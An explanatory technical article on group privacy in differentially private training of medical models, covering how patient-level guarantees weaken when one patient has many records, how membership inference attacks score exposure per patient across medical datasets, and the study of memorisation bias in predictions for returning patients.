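# Group privacy in differentially private training when one patient contributes many records

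## What differential privacy protects, and what changes when one patient has many records

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one unit of its data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for databases of personal information. Machine learning researchers later applied it to training models, where the result is the trained model. The training procedure protects each unit of data by adding enough random noise that a model trained with that unit is hard to tell from a model trained without it.

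The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on the unit it protects. Suppose a hospital trains a model on past admissions to predict which patients will return within a month, and one patient has ten admissions in the training set. Each admission is one record, or training example. Evaluations of private language models mostly treat the record as the unit, as Chua, Huang and colleagues point out in *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024). A hospital that does the same can correctly report a strong guarantee for each of the ten admissions, but the guarantee for the patient is far weaker, and a short calculation shows by how much.

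### The definition and its unit

Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they are identical except that one of them contains one extra unit. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

An outcome here is a trained model or anything computed from it. The main parameter is ε. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, every outcome is equally likely with or without the unit, so the model has learned nothing from its data. At ε = 1, leaving δ aside, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the unit as without it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025), a survey of private synthetic data, describes ε below 10 as a reasonable choice and ε below 1 as strong.

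The small number δ allows for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. The usual advice is to keep it well below 1/n, where n is the number of records. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, justifies this with a worst case in which a procedure, with probability δ for each record, emits an output that could not occur unless that record were in the data. An attacker would then identify δn records on average, so δ has to be much smaller than 1/n for that number to stay near zero. The Gaussian noise used in private training does not fail this catastrophically, because when the limit at ε breaks, a somewhat larger limit still holds.

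The guarantee holds in the worst case, even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset, has unlimited computing power and can consult outside sources. It covers only the difference that one unit makes. A model that learns from thousands of patients that smoking is associated with lung disease will raise its risk estimate for a smoker whether or not that smoker's own data was included, and differential privacy does not prevent this.

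The privacy unit is the data by which neighbouring datasets differ, and the formula for differential privacy does not specify it. *How to DP-fy ML* introduces the definition with a table of hospital admissions and treats each row as a patient, so protecting a row protects a patient as long as no one is admitted more than once. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, from the documentation of an open-source privacy library, uses taxi trips instead. One person may take many trips, and a guarantee for each single trip is much weaker than one that hides whether the person took any trips at all. *PrivMedChat* (2026) describes a dialogue model whose default unit is one training example from a doctor-patient conversation, and notes that health care may require a stronger unit, in which neighbouring datasets differ by all the data from one patient or one session.

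Record-level protection is differential privacy in which neighbouring datasets differ by one record. Patient-level protection, called user-level in the general literature, uses the same inequality, but neighbours differ by all the records of one patient. Comparisons between published figures also depend on whether neighbours differ by replacing a unit or by adding or removing one. Replacing a unit amounts to one removal plus one addition, so a given ε is about twice as strong under the replacement convention. The calculations below use the add-or-remove convention.

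### One step of private training

The standard private training method is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent, which is the ordinary procedure of adjusting a model's weights in many small steps. The form in general use follows Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. One step goes like this:

1. Sample. The program picks each record independently with probability q, the sampling rate, which is often 1% or so.
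2. Clip. For each picked record it computes a gradient, a vector with one number per weight that gives the rate at which the error on that record changes as the weight changes. If the vector is longer than a fixed length C, the clipping norm, the program shrinks it to length C.
3. Sum. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. Add noise. To every coordinate of the sum it adds a random Gaussian number with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
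5. Update. It divides by the expected batch size and moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the error.

A quantity's sensitivity is the most it can change when one unit enters or leaves the data. Noise can hide a unit's contribution only if this change is bounded, and an unclipped gradient has no useful upper limit on its length. After each record's gradient is clipped to length at most C, one record can change the sum by at most C, so noise proportional to C is enough to obscure its contribution.

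Sampling also helps. At a sampling rate q of 1%, a record has no direct effect on about 99 steps out of 100, and an attacker does not know which steps used it. For small ε, this reduces the privacy loss of each step from ε to roughly qε.

Privacy loss accumulates during training because every step uses the data again. Composition rules add up the losses. The simplest rule sums the ε's and the δ's of all steps. This greatly overstates the total, because the noise is fresh at each step and the losses partly cancel. Privacy accounting adds them more carefully. Abadi and colleagues showed that the total ε grows with the square root of the number of steps. For a sampling rate of 1%, a noise multiplier of 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, their accounting gave an ε of about 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best general theorem of the time.

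The program clips the gradient of each of the patient's ten admissions separately, so the patient can move the sum by up to C for each admission in the batch, or 10C if all ten are there. The noise still has a standard deviation of σC. At a sampling rate of 1%, at least one of the ten admissions is in the batch in 9.6% of steps, so over 10,000 steps the patient directly influences about 960, compared with about 100 for a single record. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the general rule that DP-SGD protects the unit whose gradient the program clips, which in this case is an admission.

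### From one record to ten

Group privacy is the guarantee that a record-level method gives to any k records taken together. Here the group is one patient's records, not a demographic group. The guarantee follows from applying the definition of differential privacy to each step in a chain of datasets that change by one record at a time.

Let D₀ be the hospital's dataset without any of the patient's admissions, D₁ the same dataset with the first admission, D₂ with the first two, and so on up to D₁₀, which contains all ten. Each dataset in the chain is a neighbour of the next. Write P₀, P₁, …, P₁₀ for the probabilities that training on each of them produces a model in some set S. Record-level protection gives

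P₁₀ ≤ e^ε · P₉ + δ, and also P₉ ≤ e^ε · P₈ + δ.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

P₁₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · P₈ + δ(1 + e^ε).

Eight more substitutions lead to

P₁₀ ≤ e^(10ε) · P₀ + δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^(9ε)).

The same argument works from D₀ up to D₁₀, so it covers adding records as well as removing them. For k records, ε becomes kε and δ becomes δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), which sums to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) gives the bound in this closed form for any neighbouring relation. No model has to be trained on the intermediate datasets, because the definition covers all neighbouring datasets, including hypothetical ones such as a hospital's records with only four of the patient's ten admissions.

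ε grows in proportion to k, while δ grows exponentially in k because each additional record multiplies the δ from the earlier records by another e^ε.

If each record has a respectable guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the guarantee for a patient with ten admissions is ε = 10 and δ = 0.0128. The last column of the table shows how certain an attacker who starts from even odds can become, ignoring δ.

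| Admissions | ε | δ | Attacker's certainty at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000001 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0000037 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.000011 | 95.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.000086 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0128 | 99.995% |
| 15 | 15 | above 1 | no limit |

At fifteen admissions the calculated δ is about 1.9. A probability never exceeds 1, so any procedure satisfies the inequality when δ is 1 or more, even one that publishes the whole dataset. The formula therefore gives no guarantee here, although the training may still protect the patient to some degree.

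Many texts use a simpler version, in which δ becomes k·e^(kε)·δ. It is correct but looser than the series, giving a δ of 0.22 instead of 0.013 for the ten admissions. *How to DP-fy ML* applies the simpler version to a person with at most 20 examples. Guarantees of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for each example become ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the person. The exact series would lower that δ to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁸, but ε would still be 40. The guide concludes that a method with direct user-level protection, or a smaller limit on examples, may be the better choice.

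The formula can also be used to find the per-record guarantee needed to protect a patient to a chosen level. For a patient with ten admissions to have a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, each record needs ε = 0.1 and δ of about 0.00000006. Ponomareva and colleagues offer the rule of thumb of dividing both parameters by the number of records, but in this example that gives the patient a δ 1.6 times the target. In DP-SGD, the noise needed is roughly inversely proportional to ε, so cutting ε tenfold means adding about ten times the noise at every step.

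The square-root growth of privacy loss under composition does not generally apply to groups of records, so ten records from one patient can more than triple the loss from one record. Ten training steps use ten independent draws of noise, which partly average out in the patient's favour, whereas ten records in the same step are protected by a single draw. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) replaces the pair (ε, δ) with a full curve of the attacker's possible error rates. It proves a group bound in those terms and shows that no better bound holds for all procedures.

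The chain argument uses only one (ε, δ) pair, so a tighter bound may be possible for a particular training procedure. In *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, Ganesh (2024) computes tighter bounds for DP-SGD directly from its sampling and noise.

### What an attacker can conclude

The entries in the table's last column come from Bayes' rule. Suppose an attacker has the trained model and wants to know whether a certain admission was in the training data, which is called a membership inference attack. If the attacker initially thinks both possibilities equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1. Seeing the model multiplies these odds by the ratio of the model's probability with the admission in the training data to its probability without it. Differential privacy with δ = 0 keeps that ratio at or below e^ε. At ε = 1, the odds rise to at most 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of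 e/(1 + e), or 73%.

For the patient with ten admissions, the attacker wants to know whether the patient was in the data at all. The ratio can now be as large as e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the attacker's certainty as high as 99.995%. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) uses the same expression, e^(kε)/(1 + e^(kε)), as the upper limit on the accuracy of any test for detecting k records.

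An attacker will often start with less than even odds. Suppose the model comes from a clinic for a rare disease, and the attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular acquaintance was treated there. At ε = 1, that probability can rise to at most 2.7% if the acquaintance has one record and 99.6% if they have ten, so the low starting probability gives almost no protection to a patient with ten records.

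These percentages leave out δ, which is no longer small. With a δ of 0.0128, a procedure that behaved in the worst possible way would fully expose about 13 of every 1,000 patients with ten admissions. DP-SGD does not behave like that, but the (ε, δ) guarantee alone no longer rules it out.

All of these figures are upper bounds on what the best possible attacker could learn from worst-case data. Someone attacking a real model will usually learn less.

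### Why similar records leak more

The derivation makes no assumption about what the ten admissions contain, so the kε bound holds whether they are ten copies of the same visit or ten unrelated emergencies over thirty years. Abadi and colleagues list group privacy among the useful properties of differential privacy, noting that the guarantee degrades gracefully if a dataset contains correlated inputs, such as several from the same individual. Correlation between one patient's records affects how close the actual leakage comes to the bound, but does not break it.

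A patient's effect on the summed gradient is the vector sum of their clipped gradients, each of length at most C, so it depends on how closely those gradients agree in direction. Ten gradients of length C have a sum of length 10C if they point the same way, but only √10 · C, or about 3.2C, if they are at right angles to each other. More generally, if k gradients of length C all have the same pairwise cosine similarity c (1 for identical directions, 0 for right angles), their sum has length C√(k + k(k − 1)c). Gradients that point in opposite directions cancel, and gradients shorter than C contribute less.

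Suppose a single training step uses every record and has a noise multiplier of 4. An attacker sees the noisy sum of gradients, knows everyone else's gradients, and must decide, from even odds, whether this patient took part. The best possible test is correct with the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below d/(2σ), where d is the length of the patient's total contribution to the sum and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

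| The patient's records | Length of their sum | Attacker is right |
|---|---|---|
| One admission | C | 55% |
| Ten, at right angles | 3.2C | 65% |
| Ten, cosine 0.5 between each pair | 7.4C | 82% |
| Ten, identical | 10C | 89% |

The last three rows have the same number of records and the same formal guarantee, but the attacker's advantage over a coin toss is more than twice as large for identical records as for unrelated ones. The hospital would need ten times the noise to bring the ten identical records back to the 55% in the first row. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) gives the same scaling for tables of counts, where a person with K records contributes up to K times the signal and requires K times the noise.

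In real training with sampling, the ten admissions seldom appear in the same batch. At a sampling rate of 1%, two or more do so in about 0.4% of steps. Similarity between admissions still matters to an attacker who sees only the finished model, because their contributions to the weights add up across steps if they point in the same direction, but spread across different directions if they are at right angles.

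Auditors of private training deliberately use repeated records. Jagielski and colleagues constructed one artificial data point, put k copies of it into a training set, and trained many models with and without the copies. They measured how reliably a test could separate the two sets of models, then calculated the smallest ε consistent with the result, dividing by k as group privacy allows. On standard benchmark datasets, their lower limits came within about a factor of ten of the proven ε. The points were designed to be as detectable as possible, so these results are better evidence about the bound than about ordinary patients.

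Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) studied a case closer to the ordinary one in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters on emails, social media comments and news articles, then tried to tell whose text was in the training data. Their attacker does not need the training records, only a few other texts by the same person. The attacker scores these texts by how much more probable the fine-tuned model makes them than a reference model that was not trained on the person's data does. Under simplifying assumptions, the average score is at most the person's share of the training data multiplied by a measure of how much their writing differs from everyone else's.

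Consistent with this, the people easiest to detect in the experiments were those who contributed a large fraction of the data, those whose writing was unusual, and those with a recognisable feature in all their texts. When the experimenters created artificial users by slightly modifying real ones, the attack's AUC (a score from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect separation) rose by up to 40%. The shared feature could be as small as an email signature. A rare diagnosis code on every one of a patient's admissions seems a fair medical equivalent. Record-level differential privacy gave some defence in these experiments, which Kandpal and colleagues call partial because the method is designed to protect single examples.

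### Some k records, or everything the patient contributed

Group privacy and patient-level protection are easy to confuse because both cover many records at once. Group privacy gives a guarantee for any fixed number k of records, whoever they belong to. With ε = 1 per record, a patient with one admission has ε = 1, a patient with three has ε = 3, and a patient with ten has ε = 10. If the patient with ten is admitted again and the hospital retrains next year with the same settings, that patient's ε rises to 11. The people who are ill most often therefore get the least protection, which Chua and colleagues give as their reason for moving to the stronger unit, all of a person's records.

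Patient-level protection gives every patient the same ε. Its neighbouring datasets differ by one patient's entire contribution, so the guarantee is the same for one admission or fifty, and the hospital does not need to know in advance how many admissions a patient will have. A cap on records per patient connects record-level and patient-level protection. If no patient has more than k records in the training set, the group guarantee for k covers each patient's entire contribution, provided that the choice of which records to keep for one patient does not depend on other patients' data. Without a cap, k must be at least the number of records held by the patient with the most, and the table above shows that the resulting guarantee can easily be meaningless.

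A hospital can state privacy guarantees for both records and users. Ponomareva and colleagues note that some methods support a stronger guarantee for records and a weaker one for users at the same time, and *Hybrid-PDP* (2026) enforces both together.

For the patient with ten admissions, the hospital has roughly four courses open:

- It can keep one admission per patient and discard the other nine, after which the record and the patient are the same unit.
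- It can cap admissions at some k and choose the noise so that the guarantee for k records together is acceptable.
- It can use whole-patient clipping, which samples patients instead of records, combines each sampled patient's gradients and clips the result once, so that nobody moves the sum by more than C however many admissions they have.
- It can fix a total privacy budget for the patient and divide it among the ten admissions, giving each a smaller ε of its own.

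## Membership attacks on patients in seven medical datasets

The group privacy bound limits what even the best possible attacker could learn about a patient with several records. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured what a realistic attacker learns by running membership inference attacks against diagnostic models for seven medical datasets and scoring each patient separately.

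A successful membership attack reveals little about a patient if the training set is drawn from the general population. But Knolle and colleagues point to a published model that predicts from blood tests how well cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training set has cancer, so a successful attack would reveal that diagnosis.

| Dataset | Contents | Records | Patients | Records per patient |
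|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 | 18.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 | 5.8 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 | 3.5 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency department visits | 418,007 | 201,213 | 2.1 |
| PTB-XL | Heart tracings | 21,799 | 18,869 | 1.2 |
| FairVision | Images of the retina | 28,542 | 28,542 | 1 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Skin images | 16,523 | unknown | counted as 1 |

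### The likelihood-ratio attack

The attacker already has a record of the target, say a chest X-ray, and can submit it to the model and see the prediction. Models tend to give slightly higher confidence on their own training examples. That alone is not enough for an attack, because some X-rays are easy and get high confidence from any model. The attacker has to know what confidence to expect for this particular X-ray, and gets that from reference models:

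1. Train many reference models on similar data, half of them with the target X-ray and half without it.
2. Submit the X-ray to each one and note its confidence p in the correct diagnosis. Convert p to ln(p/(1 − p)), the logit, because values on that scale roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one Gaussian curve to the logits from models trained with the X-ray and another to the logits from models trained without it.
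4. Submit the X-ray once to the model under attack and compute its logit.
5. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve. If the ratio is above some threshold, conclude that the X-ray was in the training data.

Suppose models trained without the X-ray have an average logit of 2 (88% confidence) and models trained with it have an average of 3 (95%), both with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the model under attack gives 95% confidence, that result is about 5.9 times as likely with the X-ray in the training data as without it. An attacker who started from even odds would then be about 86% sure that the X-ray was in the training data.

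The attacker needs only one prediction from the model and no access to its weights. Federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data, does not protect against this attack, because the attacker queries the finished model.

### Two hundred models and one score per patient

Auditors usually attack a single model and pool the results for all records into one AUC, which is an average and says nothing about any particular patient. Knolle and colleagues instead trained 200 models on each dataset, each on all the records of a random half of the patients. Any given patient was therefore in about 100 of the training sets and absent from the other 100, so the same 200 models supply both curves for every record. If the curves are Gaussian with means μ_in and μ_out and standard deviations σ_in and σ_out, the AUC of the attack on that record is

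AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. This is the chance that a model trained with the record gives it higher confidence than a model trained without it. For the X-ray in the example it is 0.92.

Knolle and colleagues first drew random halves of the records rather than of the patients, and found that this underestimated the risk for patients with several similar records. This is probably because, when one of a patient's six similar X-rays is left out, two or three of the others are usually still in the training set, so the model is almost as confident about the missing X-ray as if it had been trained on it. Splitting by patient instead compares models trained on all of a patient's records with models trained on none of them.

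A patient's score is the highest AUC among their records, because an attacker who identifies any one record as a training example learns that the patient is in the training data. A patient with nine scans at 0.50 and one at 0.98 scores 0.98, whereas the average would be 0.55.

Taking the maximum over a patient's images inflates the patient's score, because it favors images whose AUC was overestimated by chance. With 100 models on each side, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.04. That hardly matters for a patient who scores 0.98, but a patient with 18 mammograms and no exposure would score about 0.57 on average if the errors for the 18 images were independent. Errors for similar images are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller, but it may still explain part of a modest patient score on EMBED.

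### Near-perfect for some patients, near guessing on average

On every dataset, Knolle and colleagues found a small group of patients for whom the attack worked very well. The pooled AUC stayed close to 0.5, so an auditor who reported only that number would have called the models safe. The current standard practice of examining pooled results at very low false-positive rates, such as one in 10,000, did not adequately reveal the problem either.

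These were not badly trained models. Knolle and colleagues took steps against overfitting, and diagnostic AUCs on unseen patients ranged from about 0.82 to 0.94. Most of the networks were also small, with about 1.5 million parameters, and most images were only 64 pixels wide. For the skin images in Fitzpatrick 17k, the share with an attack AUC of 0.95 or more rose steeply with larger models:

| Model | Share with AUC of 0.95 or more |
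|---|---|
| Residual network, 1.5 million parameters | none |
| Larger residual network | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, 64-pixel images | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same transformer, 128-pixel images | 1 in 10 |

One in 10 is about 1,650 images. Knolle and colleagues attribute the trend to model capacity, but the last two rows have the same architecture (ViT-B/16), so much of the final hundredfold jump seems to come from more detailed images. All the models in this comparison also used settings tuned at the start of the study, which may not suit the larger ones. Diagnostic performance on the skin images rose along with exposure. On CheXpert, exposure also rose, though from a lower level, but the transformers were worse at diagnosis than the residual networks, so a hospital would take on the extra risk without any benefit.

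Fitzpatrick 17k has no patient identifiers, so each image counts as a separate patient and the 1-in-10 figure is per image. It does not measure the effect of one patient having several records. If some people have several similar images in the dataset, splitting the images into random halves will have understated their exposure, for the reason given above.

*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) showed an error in the other direction, in which training on random halves of one fixed dataset inflates these scores. Any two halves overlap substantially, so the models vary less than models trained on fresh samples of patients would, and the two curves are too narrow. The variance can be too small by a factor of two, which makes the number inside Φ too large by a factor of √2. The largest correction the paper's simple formula allows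 would lower an AUC of 0.99 to 0.95, and one of 0.95 to 0.88. The true correction may be smaller, because some of the variation comes from randomness in training, which the overlap does not reduce, and the formula corrected too much in one of the paper's experiments. The counts of near-perfect scores are therefore probably too high, though a patient at 0.99 is still badly exposed after the full correction.

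### Which records are in the most exposed 1%

Knolle and colleagues compared the make-up of a dataset with that of the 1% of its records with the highest attack AUC. In the emergency department data, records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, were 126% more common in the top 1% than overall. Records of Black patients were 31% more common, and records of patients with a cancer diagnosis were 18% more common.

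The differences were largest in the mammograms. Images with findings suspicious of cancer were 1,179% more common in the exposed group than expected, images of extremely dense breasts 755% more common, and images of almost entirely fatty breasts 90% more common. The models were trained to predict breast density, without tumour labels, so a record can stand out because of a feature that the model doesn't need for its task.

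Most of the strongly over-represented groups made up less than 20% of their dataset. Across all comparisons, smaller groups tended to be more over-represented, but the correlation was only weak to moderate. Knolle and colleagues warn that the differences by race in EMBED probably reflect differences in breast density. Every dataset has a most exposed 1%, even one in which nobody is very exposed, so these percentages show only how the risk is distributed and have to be read alongside the AUCs.

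### Attacking public chest X-ray models

Knolle and colleagues also tested what an attacker could do without the resources to train 200 models, as an auditor would. They attacked two chest X-ray models, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR, that anyone can download from the open-source library TorchXRayVision. They used a newer version of the likelihood-ratio attack that works with one or two reference models, while the earlier version needs more than 100. Their single reference model came from the same library and was trained on a third dataset, so they trained nothing themselves. To make up for the missing reference models, the attack compares the target X-ray's result with results for 500 other X-rays, whose membership the attacker does not need to know.

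Knolle and colleagues tested 25,000 X-rays each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The X-rays from each dataset were members for the model trained on it and non-members for the other model. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65, well above guessing, and the attacks used predictions that need no graphics processor. But the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attacks may have succeeded partly by telling the hospitals' images apart. Knolle and colleagues note that this makes the figures not comparable with the standard test, and argue that a real attacker would face the same mixture. The AUCs are also pooled across X-rays, so they do not show how exposed the most vulnerable patients are in either model.

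An attacker may have only part of a record. On the emergency data, some patients still had high scores when the attacker knew only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. On PTB-XL, some did when the attacker had only one of the tracing's twelve leads. For models trained on health records, *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) recommends testing membership person by person and finding out which pieces of information reveal it. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) finds that training on a patient's past records also shifts predictions for their later ones, so the attacker's record need not be an old one.

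### Models trained with record-level protection

Knolle and colleagues repeated the audit on PTB-XL and EMBED with record-level differential privacy, again training 200 models at each of several values of ε. They used DP-Adam, which clips gradients and adds noise as DP-SGD does, and set δ to one divided by the number of records, about 0.00005 for PTB-XL and 0.000003 for EMBED. Without privacy protection, the models had diagnostic AUCs of 0.916 on PTB-XL and 0.936 on EMBED. Knolle and colleagues tuned the private models at ε = 100 and reused those settings at the other values, so better tuning would probably have given higher accuracy under strong protection.

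Patients' attack scores fell as ε fell. For each ε, Knolle and colleagues also calculated the highest AUC that the record-level guarantee allows. Some patients' scores exceeded that limit at ε = 1, but in most settings none did, even though many patients had several records.

The guarantee still held, because it compares two datasets that differ by one record, whereas the models in the audit differ by whole patients. When the attacker submits a single mammogram, the models trained on it were also trained on all of that woman's other mammograms, while the models not trained on it were trained on none of them. The score therefore measures the effect of all her records together, so the limit for one record does not apply.

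Private training over many steps behaves approximately like a single release of the result with Gaussian noise, which allows a rough estimate of how far apart the limits are. With ε = 1 and the δ values above, one record can shift that result by about 0.30 standard deviations of the noise on PTB-XL and 0.25 on EMBED. If μ is this shift, the limit on the AUC is Φ(μ/√2) for one record and about Φ(kμ/√2) for k records.

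| Records from one patient | PTB-XL, limit on AUC | EMBED, limit on AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 18 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

These are approximate theoretical limits, not measured scores. For a patient with five heart tracings, a score of 0.65 would be above the limit for one record but far below the limit for five.

Knolle and colleagues say the excess is expected, and conclude that protecting every patient fully requires patient-level protection. The conclusion follows from the definitions, but the excess at ε = 1 is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because chance could explain some of the excess. With a standard error of 0.04, about one in 50 patients with a single tracing and no exposure would score above 0.58 by chance, and PTB-XL has nearly 19,000 patients. Chance alone should hardly ever produce a score above 0.7. Comparing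 patients with one record to patients with several, at the same ε, would separate chance from the effect of contributing several records.

Real attacks usually fall short of a worst-case limit, so the many patients who stayed below the limit do not show that a record-level guarantee covers people with several records.

### Attackers who use all of a patient's records

A patient with several records is more exposed because all of them influence the model during training, and because an attacker can later submit all of them and add up the evidence. The maximum score captures only the first effect because it doesn't combine evidence across records.

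Suppose a patient has ten records, each with an AUC of 0.60, and the evidence from each is independent. Adding up the ten results multiplies the signal by 10 and the noise by only √10, which raises the AUC to 0.79. A hundred such records would give 0.99. The maximum AUC across the patient's records would still be 0.60 in both cases. If the ten records are near copies, their results contain almost the same information and adding them up gains very little. Real patients are somewhere in between, so the maximum understates how well an attacker could infer a patient's membership, especially for patients with many moderately exposed records.

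Membership attacks on medical models go back at least to *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu, 2021). They trained three language models further on hospital notes and guessed that a piece of text was in the training data if the model's error on it was below the average training error. To attack an admission or a patient, they averaged the errors over all of its text and applied the same threshold. They measured leakage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For single pieces of text, leakage reached about 7% when the attacker could see the model's internals, which means guessing correctly about 53.5% of the time if members and non-members are equally likely. Averaging by admission raised the leakage, and averaging by patient generally raised it further, though for one model trained on notes from US veterans' hospitals,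 the patient attack was weaker than the single-text attack after one pass through the data (0.9% against 1.3%) and stronger after four (2.9% against 2.0%).

Jagannatha and colleagues also trained private versions with at most 50 pieces of text per patient. With a noise multiplier of 2, each piece had an ε of 0.22 and a δ of 0.000001. For 50 pieces, ε becomes 11, and the simplified group formula they quote gives a δ of about 2.8, which is no guarantee. The exact series gives a δ of 0.28, which is still a very weak guarantee for a patient. The measured leakage was nevertheless negligible. They suggest that standard phrases copied between patients' notes may have hidden the differences, or that their attack was too simple.

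Newer attacks combine the evidence from a person's records more effectively. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) attacked models that predict the next moments of a brain-wave recording from a hospital in Philadelphia. They multiplied the scores of all of a person's records, the correct way to combine independent likelihoods. Against one of the two model types, in the setting most favourable to the attacker, nearly every version of their likelihood-ratio attack identified everyone in the training set with no false alarms, in all five runs.

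That setting was small, with 20 people in each run's training set and 20 outside it, and the attacker held every record of the people under test. Each person's 14,881 records were overlapping windows cut from one minute of recording. Neighbouring windows shared 119 of their 120 time points, so the records were far from independent. The scores still ranked people correctly, but 20 non-members are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Johansson and colleagues also found that the attacks weaken as the number of people in the training set grows.

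Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, took a similar approach to heart recordings. They scored up to 2,000 ten-second windows per person and averaged the 50 highest scores, assuming that a few distinctive windows provide most of the evidence. This gave an AUC of 0.94 on one small dataset. When the attacker could see the encoder's internal representations of the windows and averaged those instead, the AUC reached 1.00 on two small datasets but only 0.52 to 0.69 on a much larger one. The non-members all came from other datasets, with different equipment and sampling rates, so Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score may partly reflect how easy it is to tell the datasets apart.

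An attacker may not need any of a patient's records to extract information from a model that generates text. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients, about 14 notes each, choosing only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. They then gave the model details that an appointment reminder might contain, such as the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice. In 95.9% of cases, the output included word-for-word text from that patient's notes, drawn on average from 2.8 different notes. About 36% of the matching text was standard template wording. The outputs also distinguished patients with and without a recorded abortion (AUC 0.91) or HIV (AUC 0.82). When the model was given only public facts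 such as age, occupation and marital status, the results were no better than chance.

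## Predictions for returning patients under record-level and patient-level protection

*Memorisation bias in medical AI*, a 2026 follow-up to the membership audit by the same team, examines a harm that, unlike membership inference, requires no attacker. It can arise when a patient whose old scans helped train a model returns to the hospital and the same model reads a new scan. The team tested whether the prediction differs from the one the patient would have received if the old scans had been left out of training, and called such a difference memorisation bias.

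Differential privacy applies to anything computed from the trained model, so a guarantee for all of a patient's earlier records together also limits how much those records can change the prediction for a later record.

### Earlier records for training, later records for testing

The team used four datasets. Three are MIMIC datasets from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The fourth is HEEDB, the Harvard-Emory ECG Database, which covers several hospitals, but the team used only the ECGs from Massachusetts General Hospital.

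| Dataset | Contents | Records | Patients | Model | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-ECG | Heart tracings | 799,981 | 161,332 | Vision transformer, 14 million parameters | 0.93 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 357,522 | 61,868 | Convolutional network, 7 million parameters | 0.80 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency visits | 418,007 | 201,213 | Random forest | 0.83 |
| HEEDB | Heart tracings | 10,457,413 | 1,802,104 | Vision transformer, 14 million parameters | 0.95 |

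The team chose a separate cut for each patient because splitting all records at the same calendar date would have left too few patients who returned with a new condition. It put each patient's records in date order and cut as late as possible while still leaving at least one condition (two on HEEDB) to appear for the first time after the cut. For example, if a patient has six heart tracings and the last new condition, atrial fibrillation, first appears in the fourth, the first three go into the training pool and the last three become test records. If a patient has only one record, or the same conditions throughout, all their records go into the training pool.

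This makes new conditions much more common among the later records than in an ordinary clinic. The team says its results show that the effect exists and in which direction, but not how often it would occur in practice.

As in the membership audit, the team trained 200 models per dataset, so every later record has 100 models that trained on the patient's history and 100 that did not. A model's output for one record is a list of probabilities, one for each diagnosis, such as the 15 heart findings on MIMIC-ECG. To compare the two groups of outputs, the team used the energy distance,

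E = 2A − B₁ − B₂,

where A is the average distance between a prediction from one group and a prediction from the other, and B₁ and B₂ are the average distances within each group. If the history makes no difference, E is close to zero. The team converted E to a p-value and corrected for the number of records tested, so that on average no more than 5% of the flagged records should be false alarms. When it divided the models at random instead of by the patient's presence, the test flagged no records in the emergency data.

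A statistically significant change can be small. If the predicted probability for a tracing varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between two averages of 100 models has a standard error of only about 0.7 points. A shift of three or four points would then be easy to detect. The team therefore also reported an effect size, the largest difference between the two groups' average predictions for any diagnosis.

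### Large shifts and missed new conditions

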